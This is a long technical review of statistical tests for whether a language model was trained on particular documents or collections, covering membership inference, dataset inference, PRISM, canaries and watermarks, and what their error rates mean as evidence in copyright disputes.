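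A document's trace fades as training continues. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end. They were still about as detectable as later ones, because the model was learning faster when it was trained on them and their peak effect was higher. Banaei and colleagues also put both models through the institute's full post-training recipe, and 89 percent of the average effect survived. The AUC fell to 0.697, and the test identified 4.7 percent of the training documents at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

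Testing many documents together is much more powerful than testing one, as the table's last column shows, but only if the non-members used for comparison are similar to the documents being tested. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on with non-members from Stack Exchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9 percent of the time.

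These results come from one small model and one late stage of its training, and a larger model or a different training schedule could give different numbers. Detection was probably easier than it would be in practice, because each inserted document began at the start of a training window, which rarely happens, and because the retrained reference model used exactly the right data, which an outsider could only guess at. The basic reference ratio was the only score planned in advance, and the refined score, the domain thresholds and the collection tests were added later.

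### What a positive result is worth

A false-positive rate of 1 percent does not mean that a flagged document is 99 percent likely to be a member. That probability also depends on how likely membership was before the test. If p is the earlier probability, the twin experiment's rates give:

probability of membership after a positive test = 0.038p / (0.038p + 0.01(1 − p))

If the developer trained on 500 of 1,000 documents, the test flags 19 of those 500 and five of the other 500, so about 79 percent of the flagged documents were in the training data. If the developer trained on only 100 of the 1,000, the test flags about four of those 100 and nine of the other 900, so only about 30 percent of the flagged documents were in the training data.

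In an ordinary American civil case, a 79 percent probability that the document was in the training data would meet the standard of proof, and a 30 percent probability would not. The same test result can lead to either figure, depending on what other evidence the publisher has, such as a contract or an email. If a publisher knows only that a crawler collected its page, a positive test adds little. About one crawled document in eighty reached the final mix for Olmo 3, and at that rate a positive test raises the probability to less than 5 percent.

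A negative result doesn't help developers much either. The test misses 96.2 percent of documents that were in the training data, so a failure to flag a document lowers the probability that it was used only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. All of these calculations assume that the 1 percent false positive rate holds for the model in dispute, which an outsider may be unable to check.

### Documents that appear many times

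Documents that are repeated in the training data are easier to detect. In the twin experiment, the average effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. The share of members detected at a 1 percent false-positive rate rose from 6 percent for one copy to 14 percent for two, 41 percent for four and 79 percent for eight. These figures are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level and one or two high-scoring non-members set the threshold. At a 79 percent detection rate, a positive test would raise a 10 percent probability of membership to about 90 percent. Hayes and colleagues also found that the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a small model twice on half of its data instead of once on all of it.

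This could matter in practice, since developers such as Olmo 3's makers deliberately repeat the documents they rate most highly.

An experiment from September 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used a public index to count exact copies of sentences in the pretraining data of OLMo 2 and Pythia. The sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from the middle of six famous novels. On the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the loss score's AUC did not improve as the number of copies increased. It was 0.66 for sentences with one to nine copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99, and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999.

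Only famous lines were easy to detect. For twelve of them, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUC was 0.83. But a famous line may be easy to predict for reasons other than the number of copies, and lines that are common in one body of training data are also common in the other, so Nik Khah could not separate the effect of the copies from the effect of fame.

The two bodies of data often contain different numbers of copies of an ordinary sentence, which allowed a better comparison. Nik Khah ran 747 sentences through a model from each family to test whether the family trained on more copies of a sentence predicted it better. Among sentences from the same book, it did, but only slightly. For models with about 7 billion parameters, the correlation between extra copies and extra loss was −0.08, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. For a larger pair of models, it was −0.07,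 which could be due to chance.

Text length partly explains why eight copies were enough in one experiment when hundreds made no difference in another. Banaei and colleagues scored whole papers. For papers that the model had seen once, the AUC was 0.726 with the first 4,096 tokens but 0.587 with only the first 16. They also had a nearly perfect reference model, whereas Nik Khah used either the loss alone or a model from another family with different training data. Timing probably matters too, because the inserted papers all appeared in the last 50 billion tokens of training, while the copies of the novels were in the much larger pretraining data.

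The choice of non-members may also have hidden some of the effect. Most of Nik Khah's non-members were real sentences with one word changed, and training on the original sentence probably makes the altered one easier to predict too. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Repetition strengthens the trace, but a newspaper that tests a few sentences on a commercial model without a close reference should not expect to detect it at eight copies, or even at several hundred.

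In more than 90 percent of Nik Khah's pairs of original and altered sentences, the OLMo 2 models predicted the original more easily. The margin was about the same whether the original had appeared in the training data once or a hundred times, because the author's word fitted better than the replacement. A claimant could therefore run the same comparison on a novel and get a result that looks overwhelming but doesn't show that the model was trained on it.

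Nik Khah's study covers only short literary sentences and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its counts leave out copies with different punctuation and any copies in OLMo 2's mid-training data.

### A developer who paraphrases

Everything so far assumes that the developer trained on the original wording. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the developer trains on a rewritten version instead. They imagine a dispute in which a prosecutor has a text and access to the model, the accused developer may have rewritten its training data, and a judge must decide without seeing that data. To count as robust in this setting, a test must give a text nearly the same score, within a fixed margin, after it is rewritten without changing its meaning.

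Ertan and colleagues built a paraphrasing system to find out whether existing tests meet this condition. The system leaves headings, citations and computer code alone, writes three versions of each passage of prose, and keeps the one that best preserves the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three epochs (passes through the data) on either the original texts or the paraphrases, then ran the tests using the original wording.

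The reference ratio became much less accurate. In one form of fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, its AUC on general web pages fell from 0.916 to 0.681. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, it identified 18.5 percent of members when the model had trained on the originals and 3.4 percent when the model had trained on paraphrases. Also removing names, numbers and dates lowered the figure to 1.5 percent.

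The models trained on paraphrases still seemed to learn the content. Other language models graded their answers to questions about the texts, and they averaged 52.8, compared with 49.5 for models trained on the originals and 47.8 for the model before fine-tuning. These differences are small, and scores from automated judges are noisy.

Even with paraphrasing, the tests still had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights. Ertan and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a court, because paraphrasing shifts the scores and a judge could not set a reliable threshold. The experiment covered only fine-tuning, where a model sees each text several times. Pretraining would leave a weaker signal for paraphrasing to hide.

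If membership means that the exact text was in the training data, a test should report that a text used only in paraphrase was not a member. That may be the wrong answer for a copyright claim. A developer could also weaken the test's signal this way without trying to hide anything, since rewriting text is an ordinary way to produce synthetic data.

A prosecutor could respond by testing many paraphrases of a text and combining the scores. Ertan and colleagues suggest this but have not tried it. The judge in their scenario also has less access to evidence than some real judges, such as the one in the Midjourney case, where the studios won access to the training data. A developer that paraphrased books to avoid detection would probably have the original files, the prompts and the rewritten text on its servers, and a court could order it to hand them over.

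## Testing whether a whole collection was in the training data

The publisher with 500 articles suspects that a developer took its whole archive, so it can test the archive as a unit. Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents into a single conclusion about the collection, but it doesn't identify which articles the developer used.

### How dataset inference works

Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed the method in 2021 for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Training tends to push the examples a classifier learns from away from the boundary between categories, so on average they lie farther from it than new examples do. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) showed that this early version could lead to a false accusation against a developer who had used different data drawn from the same overall population of material.

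Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the idea to language models. Their test needs two sets of text. The suspect set is what the developer may have used, such as the 500 articles. The held-out set is comparable material that the developer can't have used, such as articles the publisher never released. The test has five steps:

1. The tester divides each set at random into part A and part B.
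2. The tester runs the texts in part A through the model and computes 52 membership scores for each, including versions of the loss, Min-K% and the reference ratio.
3. A linear regression finds which scores best separate the suspect texts in part A from the held-out ones, and gives each score a weight. No single score works on every kind of text.
4. The tester computes the same scores for part B and uses the weights to combine them into one number per text.
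5. A t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, compares the suspect and held-out texts in part B.

The test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the developer had not trained on the suspect set. It needs fresh texts in part B because a regression on 52 scores can fit a pattern in part A that arose by chance.

Maini and colleagues tried the test on the Pythia models and 20 subsets of the Pile, the public collection of text those models trained on. They compared 1,000 training texts from each subset with 1,000 that the Pile's makers had set aside, and counted a p-value below 0.1 as a detection. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the p-value was below 0.001 for 19 subsets and 0.01 for the other. To check for false detections, they compared two halves of the set-aside texts, and no p-value was lower than 0.58. About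 100 texts were enough to detect more than half of the subsets.

A threshold of 0.1 sounds lenient, since a test that just met it would accuse one innocent developer in ten. Theirs was stricter in practice. They repeated the test with ten random splits and combined the results:

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

If all ten splits gave the same p-value, that value would have to be about 0.01 or lower for the combined p-value to fall below 0.1. The rule also moves unremarkable p-values towards 1. For example, ten p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.999, so a combined p-value near 1 is not strong evidence that the developer left the collection out.

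The test can also miss collections that a model did train on. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model further on five collections, then ran the test on it. At a threshold of 0.05, the test detected only two of the five. It gave no false positives on the original model, which had not been trained on them.

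### How many documents a test needs

Suppose the publisher pairs each published article with a similar unpublished one and measures how much better the model predicts the published one. Each difference is mostly noise, plus a small effect of training if the model was trained on the published article. Averaging over n pairs leaves the effect unchanged but divides the noise by the square root of n, so 100 pairs cut the noise to a tenth.

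The OLMo 2 twin experiment gives realistic numbers. The average difference was 0.0221 in log-probability per token, and the standard deviation between pairs was 0.0309. Dividing the first by the second gives an effect size, d, of 0.71. The number of pairs needed is then:

n = ((z for the false-alarm rate + z for the detection rate) / d)²

The z values from the normal distribution are 1.645 for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and 0.842 for an 80 percent chance of detection, so n is (2.487 / 0.71)², or about 12.3. This rounds up to the 13 pairs that Banaei and colleagues report. A publisher accusing a company of copying might want a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which raises the first z value to 3.090 and the number of pairs needed to 31.

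The stricter level requires about 2.5 times as many pairs, whatever the effect size. If the reference is the public copy of the model from before mid-training instead of the twin, the stricter level raises the number from 87 pairs to about 218.

The publisher has 500 articles, but it can test only those that have an unpublished partner. If it has only 40 suitable partners and uses the public copy as its reference, it has about an even chance of detecting training at the 5 percent significance level and about an 8 percent chance at the 0.1 percent level.

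If the developer's filters removed half of the articles, the average effect would be about half as large and the test would need four times as many pairs. At the 0.1 percent level, it would need about 870 pairs, which exceeds the number of articles the publisher has. All these figures also assume that an article affects the suspected model as strongly as it affected the small OLMo 2 model.

### Finding a fair comparison

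Averaging removes random noise but not a systematic difference between the published and held-out articles. If the published ones are slightly easier for the model for some reason other than training, testing more of them makes a false accusation more likely. At the 5 percent significance level, a bias one-tenth the size of the training effect in the twin experiment would produce a false accusation about 8 percent of the time with 13 pairs and nearly half the time with 500.

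The two sets must therefore come from the same distribution, but *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detection methods, concludes that this is rarely feasible. The obvious sources of held-out text all have problems.

A publisher could compare its older articles with ones it published after the developer finished collecting data. As with the Wikipedia passages in earlier benchmarks, the later articles mention newer events and may cover different subjects. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) considers a narrower comparison between articles from just before and just after the model's cut-off date. This reduces the difference but tests only the newest articles, and the developer may have copied the site a year earlier, before those articles were published. The official cut-off may also be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training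 data can include some material from after the cut-off.

Maini and colleagues suggest using rejected drafts of a book or article for comparison. But the final version is usually more complete and better organised than a draft, so a model may predict it more easily even without having trained on it.

Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne", and that a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because it trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books. News articles have the same problem, since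 other sites quote and discuss the published versions but not the drafts.

**Edited versions.** A claimant could use software to rewrite the published articles and use the results as the held-out set. Shetty and colleagues tried an existing test of this kind, PaCoST, which checks whether a model is more confident in an original than in a paraphrase. They had to adapt it because it was designed for test questions. It wrongly flagged three of five collections for a model that had trained on none of them. Rewriting changes the vocabulary, and that change can trigger the test even when the model hasn't trained on the originals.

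Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the held-out set is other work by the same author, which looks like the safest choice. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and divided them into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on the first group, then used the third as the held-out set to test whether the model had trained on the second. The test falsely indicated that it had, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five snippets from each post and below 0.001 when they took more.

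Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in subject between posts. The test probably also contributed by treating snippets as independent, even though 25 snippets from a post about one piece of software all share its vocabulary. A publisher with 500 articles should therefore count them as 500 pieces of evidence, no matter how many passages it cuts them into.

Someone checking whether a model trained on a benchmark's practice questions might use its official test questions for comparison. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, did this with OLMo 2 and two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. Dataset inference wrongly indicated that all three model sizes had trained on the practice questions of both benchmarks. The practice and test questions may differ in difficulty or style.

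Zhao and colleagues point out that a dishonest author could deliberately choose a mismatched held-out set to accuse an innocent developer. Whoever judges the result therefore needs to know both the p-value and how the claimant chose the held-out texts.

### Synthetic held-out text

Zhao and colleagues proposed generating a held-out set for collections that have no natural one. A tester cuts the suspect documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them and fine-tunes a separate language model on most of them. The tester then splits each remaining snippet in two and has that model write a new ending for the first half. The real endings become the suspect set, and the generated ones become the held-out set.

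The invented endings have to be hard to tell from the originals. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for paraphrases, a classifier distinguished them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. With the invented endings, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to guessing.

Even a small remaining difference between the real and invented endings could cause a false accusation, so the method corrects for it by comparing two classifiers that distinguish real endings from invented ones. The first uses only the text, while the second also uses the suspected model's membership scores. If the second does significantly better, the scores differ between real and invented endings in a way that the wording doesn't explain, and the tester concludes that the developer trained on the real ones.

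The p-value was 0.01 for the blogger's posts that the model had trained on and 0.13 for those it had not. The researchers also tested 16 subsets of the Pile on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Every p-value was at most 0.04 for text in the training data and at least 0.06 for other text, so a threshold of 0.05 separated the two without error. But the margin is thin, and at the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues used, the test would have wrongly identified text from four of the 16 subsets as training data.

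Zarzecki and colleagues later tested the method on four Pile subsets and four sizes of Pythia model. For each pairing of subset and model, they checked training text and other text, for a total of 32 checks at the 0.1 threshold. With 2,000 texts from each subset, the method was right 12 times, while answering "not used" every time would have been right 16 times. The method never detected the training text, and it wrongly identified Hacker News posts as training data for all four models.

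The generator had too little text to learn from, and the text-only classifier could recognise its endings with AUCs of about 0.8 to 0.9. The researchers also generated endings of 128 tokens, longer than Zhao and colleagues recommend, which may have made them easier to spot. When they used endings that Zhao and colleagues had released, from generators trained on nearly the full subsets, the method was right in 23 of 32 cases. It never wrongly identified a set as training text, but it missed nine of the 16 sets that were.

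The 500-article publisher would fall between these cases. At 1,000 tokens per article, its archive would yield about 7,800 snippets, far fewer than a Pile subset contains. The blog experiment suggests that a small archive can be enough for the test, but it used only one author and a model fine-tuned on that author's posts. Fine-tuning probably left a stronger trace than pretraining would.

### Testing that a collection was not used

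A developer accused of using the archive might want to prove that it did not. A high p-value from dataset inference can't prove this, since the test may have been too weak to detect the archive's use. Shetty and colleagues designed PRISM, a test that looks for positive evidence that a model did not train on a collection.

PRISM uses a refined version of Min-K% to rank the documents in the collection by how hard they are for a model to predict. The order should be much the same for two models that have not trained on the documents. Training on them changes the order, because the documents that were hardest to predict become easier.

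The test compares the suspected model with two others. The reference model is an open model that is known not to have trained on the collection. The second is a copy of the reference model that the tester fine-tunes on the collection while also teaching it to imitate the suspected model. This copy stands in for what the suspected model would look like if it had trained on the collection. The test then computes:

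Δ = (rank correlation of suspected model and reference) − (rank correlation of suspected model and fine-tuned copy)

A rank correlation of 1 means two models rank the documents in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. If Δ is clearly above zero, the suspected model behaves more like one that never trained on the collection. The tester recomputes Δ on 10,000 random resamples of the documents and clears the developer if fewer than 5 percent of the resamples give a value of zero or less.

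For a set of medical texts, a Pythia model that had not trained on them had a correlation of 0.836 with the reference and 0.420 with the copy, a difference (Δ) of 0.416. A version that had trained on them had correlations of 0.328 and 0.590, so Δ was −0.262.

Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on eight collections. It cleared four Pythia models that had not trained on them, on all eight. It did not clear the version that had trained on the collections, though the lowest p-value was 0.113. PRISM also cleared that version on seven of eight sets of comparable texts kept out of its training.

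These results call for some caution because on five of the eight collections, Δ was slightly above zero even for the model that had trained on them. PRISM did not clear the model only because the samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. For the scientific papers, Δ was 0.054 with 500 documents. The same Δ with 2,000 documents would give a p-value of about 0.01, and PRISM would wrongly clear the model.

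PRISM's result also depends on the reference model. With either of two smaller reference models, PRISM wrongly cleared the trained model on three of four collections. It can also wrongly clear a model if the fine-tuned copy doesn't imitate the suspected model closely enough. A developer that could try several reference models and settings and report only one result might find a combination that cleared its model. A neutral expert should therefore choose the reference model and settings before running the test.

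PRISM also assumes that the developer used either the whole collection or none of it, so it can't settle a case in which filters removed half of the articles. The reference model must predate the collection or come from a developer that can show it left the collection out. This is feasible for articles from 2025, but any open model that predates an archive from 2005 would be far too weak to serve as a reference. The only trained model in the experiments had 410 million parameters and was trained on the collections in a short additional run.

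Within those limits, a developer could use PRISM to support a denial without handing over its training data. The developer would give an expert the model's token probabilities for the disputed articles, and the expert would run the test. A company that had shared confidential documents with a developer under a contract that forbade training on them could ask for the same check. The test needs about 150 documents and no held-out set. A result in the developer's favour would support its records, but would be weak evidence if it refused to produce them.

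### Who can use these tests

Dataset inference suits a large publisher best, because a newspaper, for example, may have hundreds of finished but unpublished articles on the same subjects and from the same years as its published ones. The newspaper must keep these articles secret, because a developer that obtained them could train later models on them. The test also requires token probabilities. For closed models, Maini and colleagues assume that a trusted third party will get access to the model's loss and run the test, and acknowledge this would need a legal framework.

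A novelist with one published book and a few early drafts is in a much weaker position. The drafts are a poor comparison, and one book may not contain enough text to train a good generator. If the model is closed and returns only text, the novelist can't compute the scores.

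## Whether the error rate of an outside test can be known

A publisher that brings a positive test result to court will have to say how often the test wrongly flags a model that was not trained on the work. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can determine that rate for a commercial model. If they are right, neither membership inference nor dataset inference can prove that such a model was trained on the work, even if the tests improve.

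### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. To convince a judge, a claimant must show that a positive result would be unlikely if the developer had not trained on the work. In other words, the test needs a low false-positive rate.
2. The rate that matters concerns one text and many possible models. It is the chance that the developer's training process, run without the work, would produce a model that tests positive for it.
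3. Measuring that chance would mean repeating the training without the work, many times over. Outsiders know neither the data nor the full procedure, and they could not afford the computing.
4. Testers therefore use a substitute, which is to run the test on other texts that the developer can't have used. This measures how one model behaves on many texts, which is a different quantity.
5. So the claimant can't establish the false-positive rate, and a positive result is not reliable evidence that the developer used the work.

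Zhang and colleagues define "without the work" by imagining that the developer collected the work along with everything else, then flipped a coin to decide whether to delete it. If the work were deleted, its reviews, quotations and near-copies would stay in the training data. The work can be one article or a whole archive, so the argument covers dataset inference too.

The quantities in steps 2 and 4 can be far apart, as an artificial example shows. Suppose that half of all possible training runs without the disputed article would produce a model with a loss of 0 on it, and the other half a model with a loss of 1. On every other unseen text, the loss is always 1. The test flags any text with a loss below 0.5. A publisher that tries the test on 10,000 other unseen texts will find no false positives, but the false positive rate for the disputed article is 50 percent. Studying the one model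 that the developer released would not reveal that rate.

Real models are less extreme, but error rates still vary greatly between texts. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports false-positive rates on unseen samples from the same narrow groups as the flagged ones that were up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset.

### Open recipes and uncertain rates

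Step 3 does not hold for every model. When a developer releases its data and training recipe, outsiders can retrain the model with a given document left out, as Banaei and colleagues did with OLMo 2. Zhang and colleagues accept that membership inference is sound when researchers control the training. But if the training data is public, the publisher can simply search the data for its own articles.

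The error rate is harder to know when the model is closed. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes an auditor as usually having a single deployed model and no way to train others for comparison. A reference model built from an open recipe would differ from the closed one in its data, its size and many other respects. A court could order the developer to retrain its model without the work, but ordering it to hand over its records would be far cheaper.

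Step 1 may require more than the law does. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a technique's known or potential error rate as one of several factors when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. A judge can also weigh an imperfect test alongside other evidence.

The effect of an uncertain error rate depends on how strong the test is. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, a positive result from the twin experiment's single-document test raised the probability of membership from 50 to 79 percent. But if the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4 percent, that probability could be anywhere from 88 percent down to 49 percent, which is no higher than before the test.

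A test on a whole collection can be useful even if its error rate is known less precisely. If the test detects training 80 percent of the time, its false-positive rate could be as high as 50 percent and a positive result would still raise the probability of training from 50 to 62 percent, which is enough for most American civil cases. The claimant would need some basis for saying that the false-positive rate is no higher than 50 percent, since a badly chosen comparison set can push it close to 100 percent.

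Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that these tests can't prove a case alone. A court can still give a positive result some weight if the claimant can defend its choice of comparison texts, which requires evidence about the texts as well as the model.

### Limiting the errors in a list of works

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, agree that proving the use of a single text is infeasible for large models. Their method instead limits the false identification rate, the share of works in a list that are wrongly identified as training data. Copyright claimants often need such a list. Strike 3 Holdings, for example, alleges that Meta infringed at least 2,396 of its films.

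A test with a low false-positive rate can still produce an inaccurate list of training texts. In one example, an auditor checks a million texts, 1,000 of which the developer used to train its model. A test with an 80 percent detection rate and a 0.1 percent false-positive rate would flag 800 texts that the developer used and 999 that it did not, so more than half of the list would be wrong.

Their method has four steps:

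1. The auditor scores m candidate texts, along with n texts that the developer can't have used.
2. For each candidate, the auditor computes a p-value: one plus the number of unseen texts that look at least as much like training data, divided by n + 1. A candidate that beats all of 999 unseen texts has a p-value of 0.001.
3. The auditor estimates what share of the candidates the developer did not use, and multiplies every p-value by that share. Unused candidates should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while used ones seldom have values near 1, so the number of values near 1 indicates how many candidates are unused.
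4. The auditor sorts the results from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most kα/m, where α is the share of errors the auditor will accept. The first k candidates form the list.

Suppose the publisher tests 500 articles against 40 unpublished ones and accepts a 10 percent error rate. The smallest possible p-value is 1/41. If the developer used half of the 500 articles, the scaled p-value is about 0.012. The method would then list articles only if at least 61 of them ranked above all 40 unpublished ones.

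In one experiment on the WikiMIA passages with a target error rate of 5 percent, an average of 4.94 percent of the passages the method listed as training data were listed wrongly, but the lists were short. At a 10 percent target, the method never found more than 5.9 percent of the members across three models and three membership scores. At a 50 percent target, it found 86 percent of them on one model, but about 54 percent of the candidates were members, so listing every candidate would also have met the target.

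Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the unseen texts resembling the candidates that the developer did not use. They met this condition in their experiments by randomly splitting one pool of texts the model was not trained on, using half for calibration and half as candidates. But a publisher's unused candidate articles could be years older than its unseen ones, and the age difference alone could put those candidates on the list. The method therefore helps with long lists but doesn't solve the problem in step 4 of Zhang and colleagues' argument.

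### A random code with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues propose a way around the problem for work that a claimant has not yet published. The claimant plants a canary, a random string whose only purpose is to reveal later whether a model trained on it.

Suppose the publisher writes down 1,000 random codes of the same length and format. It picks one at random, hides it in its web pages and keeps the other 999 secret. After the developer releases a model, the publisher measures the model's loss on all 1,000 codes and ranks the codes from lowest loss to highest.

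If the developer didn't train on the pages, the model doesn't depend on which code the publisher picked. Some code has to come first, perhaps because its characters form a common pattern, but the chance that it is the planted one is 1 in 1,000. This is true of every model that training without the pages could produce, so the publisher can calculate the chance without knowing anything about the training data or retraining the model.

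More generally, at most k of N codes can be in the top k places, so if the publisher accuses the developer whenever the planted code is among the top k:

false-positive rate ≤ k / N

With 1,000 codes, the error rate is at most 0.1 percent for first place, 1 percent for the top ten and 5 percent for the top 50. These bounds also hold for the artificial example with the 50 percent error rate. A model might behave strangely on one particular code, but the publisher is unlikely to have picked that code.

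The idea comes from earlier work on privacy. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains a measure called exposure, which equals log₂(N) − log₂(rank). A code that ranks first among 1,000 has an exposure of about 10, and each additional point halves the chance that the result is a coincidence.

As with the earlier tests, the value of a positive result depends on how likely training was beforehand. Suppose one crawled page in eighty reaches the training data, and a planted code ranks first half the time when the developer trains on it. Ranking first would then raise the probability of training from about 1 percent to 86 percent. A positive result from the twin experiment's single-document test would raise it to less than 5 percent.

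The claimant must also report every attempt. If it plants 100 separate codes, each with its own 999 alternatives, the probability that at least one ranks first by chance is about 9.5 percent. A dishonest claimant could also wait for the model and then invent 999 alternatives that score badly. Depositing the full list with a neutral party before publication would prevent this.

The bound also assumes that the code reaches the model only through the claimant's pages. If another site copies an article with its hidden code, the developer may have trained on that copy instead. A positive result would then be false under Zhang and colleagues' definition but correct under a neighbourhood definition, since the developer did train on a copy of the work.

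### How many copies a mark needs

The rank test limits false accusations, but it will often miss a code that the model saw only a few times. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured how much repetition is needed for detection. Copyright traps are named after the fictitious streets and words that makers of maps and dictionaries once added to catch copyists.

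They used an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. Before training, they inserted a different trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books. Most of the traps were synthetic text from another language model. The researchers varied the length of these traps and the number of copies per book, and the model went through the books twice. This table shows the AUC of the reference ratio, the best of three tests for the longest traps:

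| Trap length | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even the best result is far from reliable, and few authors could use it, because a thousand copies of a 100-token trap add up to 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment. Less predictable traps worked better, with AUCs of about 0.8 for the least predictable and 0.65 for the most predictable.

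A publisher can spread the copies across many documents instead. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) add the same random string to every document in a collection and compare the model's loss on it with the loss on other random strings. In their experiments on small models, marking more than about 200 documents brought little further gain, but longer strings continued to help.

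They also tested a less visible mark, which replaces some letters with Unicode characters that look identical. A random seed determines which letters to replace in each word. On 256 documents, this mark was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. When several rightsholders used the lookalike method independently, their marks weakened one another, which did not happen with random strings.

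Wei and colleagues tried the idea on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes, which are random-looking strings that software computes from files. BLOOM had trained on Stack Exchange posts, which contain many hashes, and the test reliably detected those that occurred at least 90 times in the training data. The publisher with 500 articles could reach that number even if filters removed four-fifths of the articles. But Wei and colleagues also found that marks become weaker as the training data grows, unless the model grows too, so the threshold may not hold for newer models.

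All of these tests need token probabilities. Some watermarks can be tested on models that return only text. They change the wording of the documents, and a model trained on those documents may show the same pattern in its output. In one version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software rewrites the text to favour the green ones. The tester then counts the green words in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that detected such a mark when 5 percent of the training text carried it. The publisher's archive would be a far smaller share, about one in 12 million of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per article.

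*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a version based on pairs of words. The secret key selects certain pairs, and the tester checks whether the words in those pairs appear together in the model's output more often than the data owner's original text would predict. The unselected pairs serve as the comparison. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) also uses only the model's output, but it tests for fine-tuning.

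The choice of key can affect the test result even for a model that was never trained on the watermarked text. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) compares models trained on watermarked text with twins trained without it. When training continued from an existing model, one of two keys gave visibly stronger signals than the other, even in the clean twins. The difference largely disappeared in models trained from scratch. A claimant should therefore compare its key with many other random keys rather than assume that a clean model would show no signal.

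### Randomness in work already published

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using random strings that some published text already contains, such as hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses, as canaries. An auditor can generate new strings in the same format and compare the model's loss on them with its loss on the published string. This could work for a programming forum, but a novel or a newspaper archive will contain few such strings. The auditor must also check where else a string appears, because the hash of a popular file may be on thousands of other sites.

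The order of items in a list can also be random. Oren, Meister and colleagues use this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) to check whether a model trained on a benchmark. If a benchmark's questions are in an arbitrary order, a model that never trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other.

The simplest form of the test shuffles the questions m times and computes:

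p = (1 + number of shuffled orders that the model finds more likely than the published one) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and much smaller values would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the benchmark into about 50 blocks. They compare the log-likelihood of the published order with the average for shuffled orders within each block, then combine the results across blocks with a t-test.

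Researchers tried an outside test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model after planting ten benchmarks in its training data, most with about 1,000 questions. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared only once, with p-values of 0.156 or higher, but detected all seven that appeared ten or more times, with p-values of about 2 in 100 billion or lower. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

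Real benchmarks may not be in a random order. MMLU, a large set of exam questions, consists of 57 files, and Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of them because the test had flagged models that could not have trained on them, including GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that the same test flagged several multilingual benchmarks for three models with about 7 billion parameters. One of these benchmarks, XQuAD, groups its questions by the paragraph they refer to, so a model might assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one without having trained on it. Oren and colleagues urge benchmark makers to shuffle their questions before release and say publicly that they did.

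The ordering test is of little use to a newspaper, whose articles appear on separate pages in an order set by events.

All of the methods that outsiders can use depend on some assumption about what the comparison texts or strings have in common with the disputed ones:

| Method | What must be true for its error rate to hold |
|---|---|
| Membership test with a threshold from unseen texts | The unseen texts resemble the disputed text in everything except training |
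| Comparison with retrained models | The retrained models match the suspected one in data and procedure |
| Dataset inference | The suspect and held-out texts come from the same distribution, and publication did not change the rest of the training data |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues' list | The unseen texts resemble the candidates that the developer did not use |
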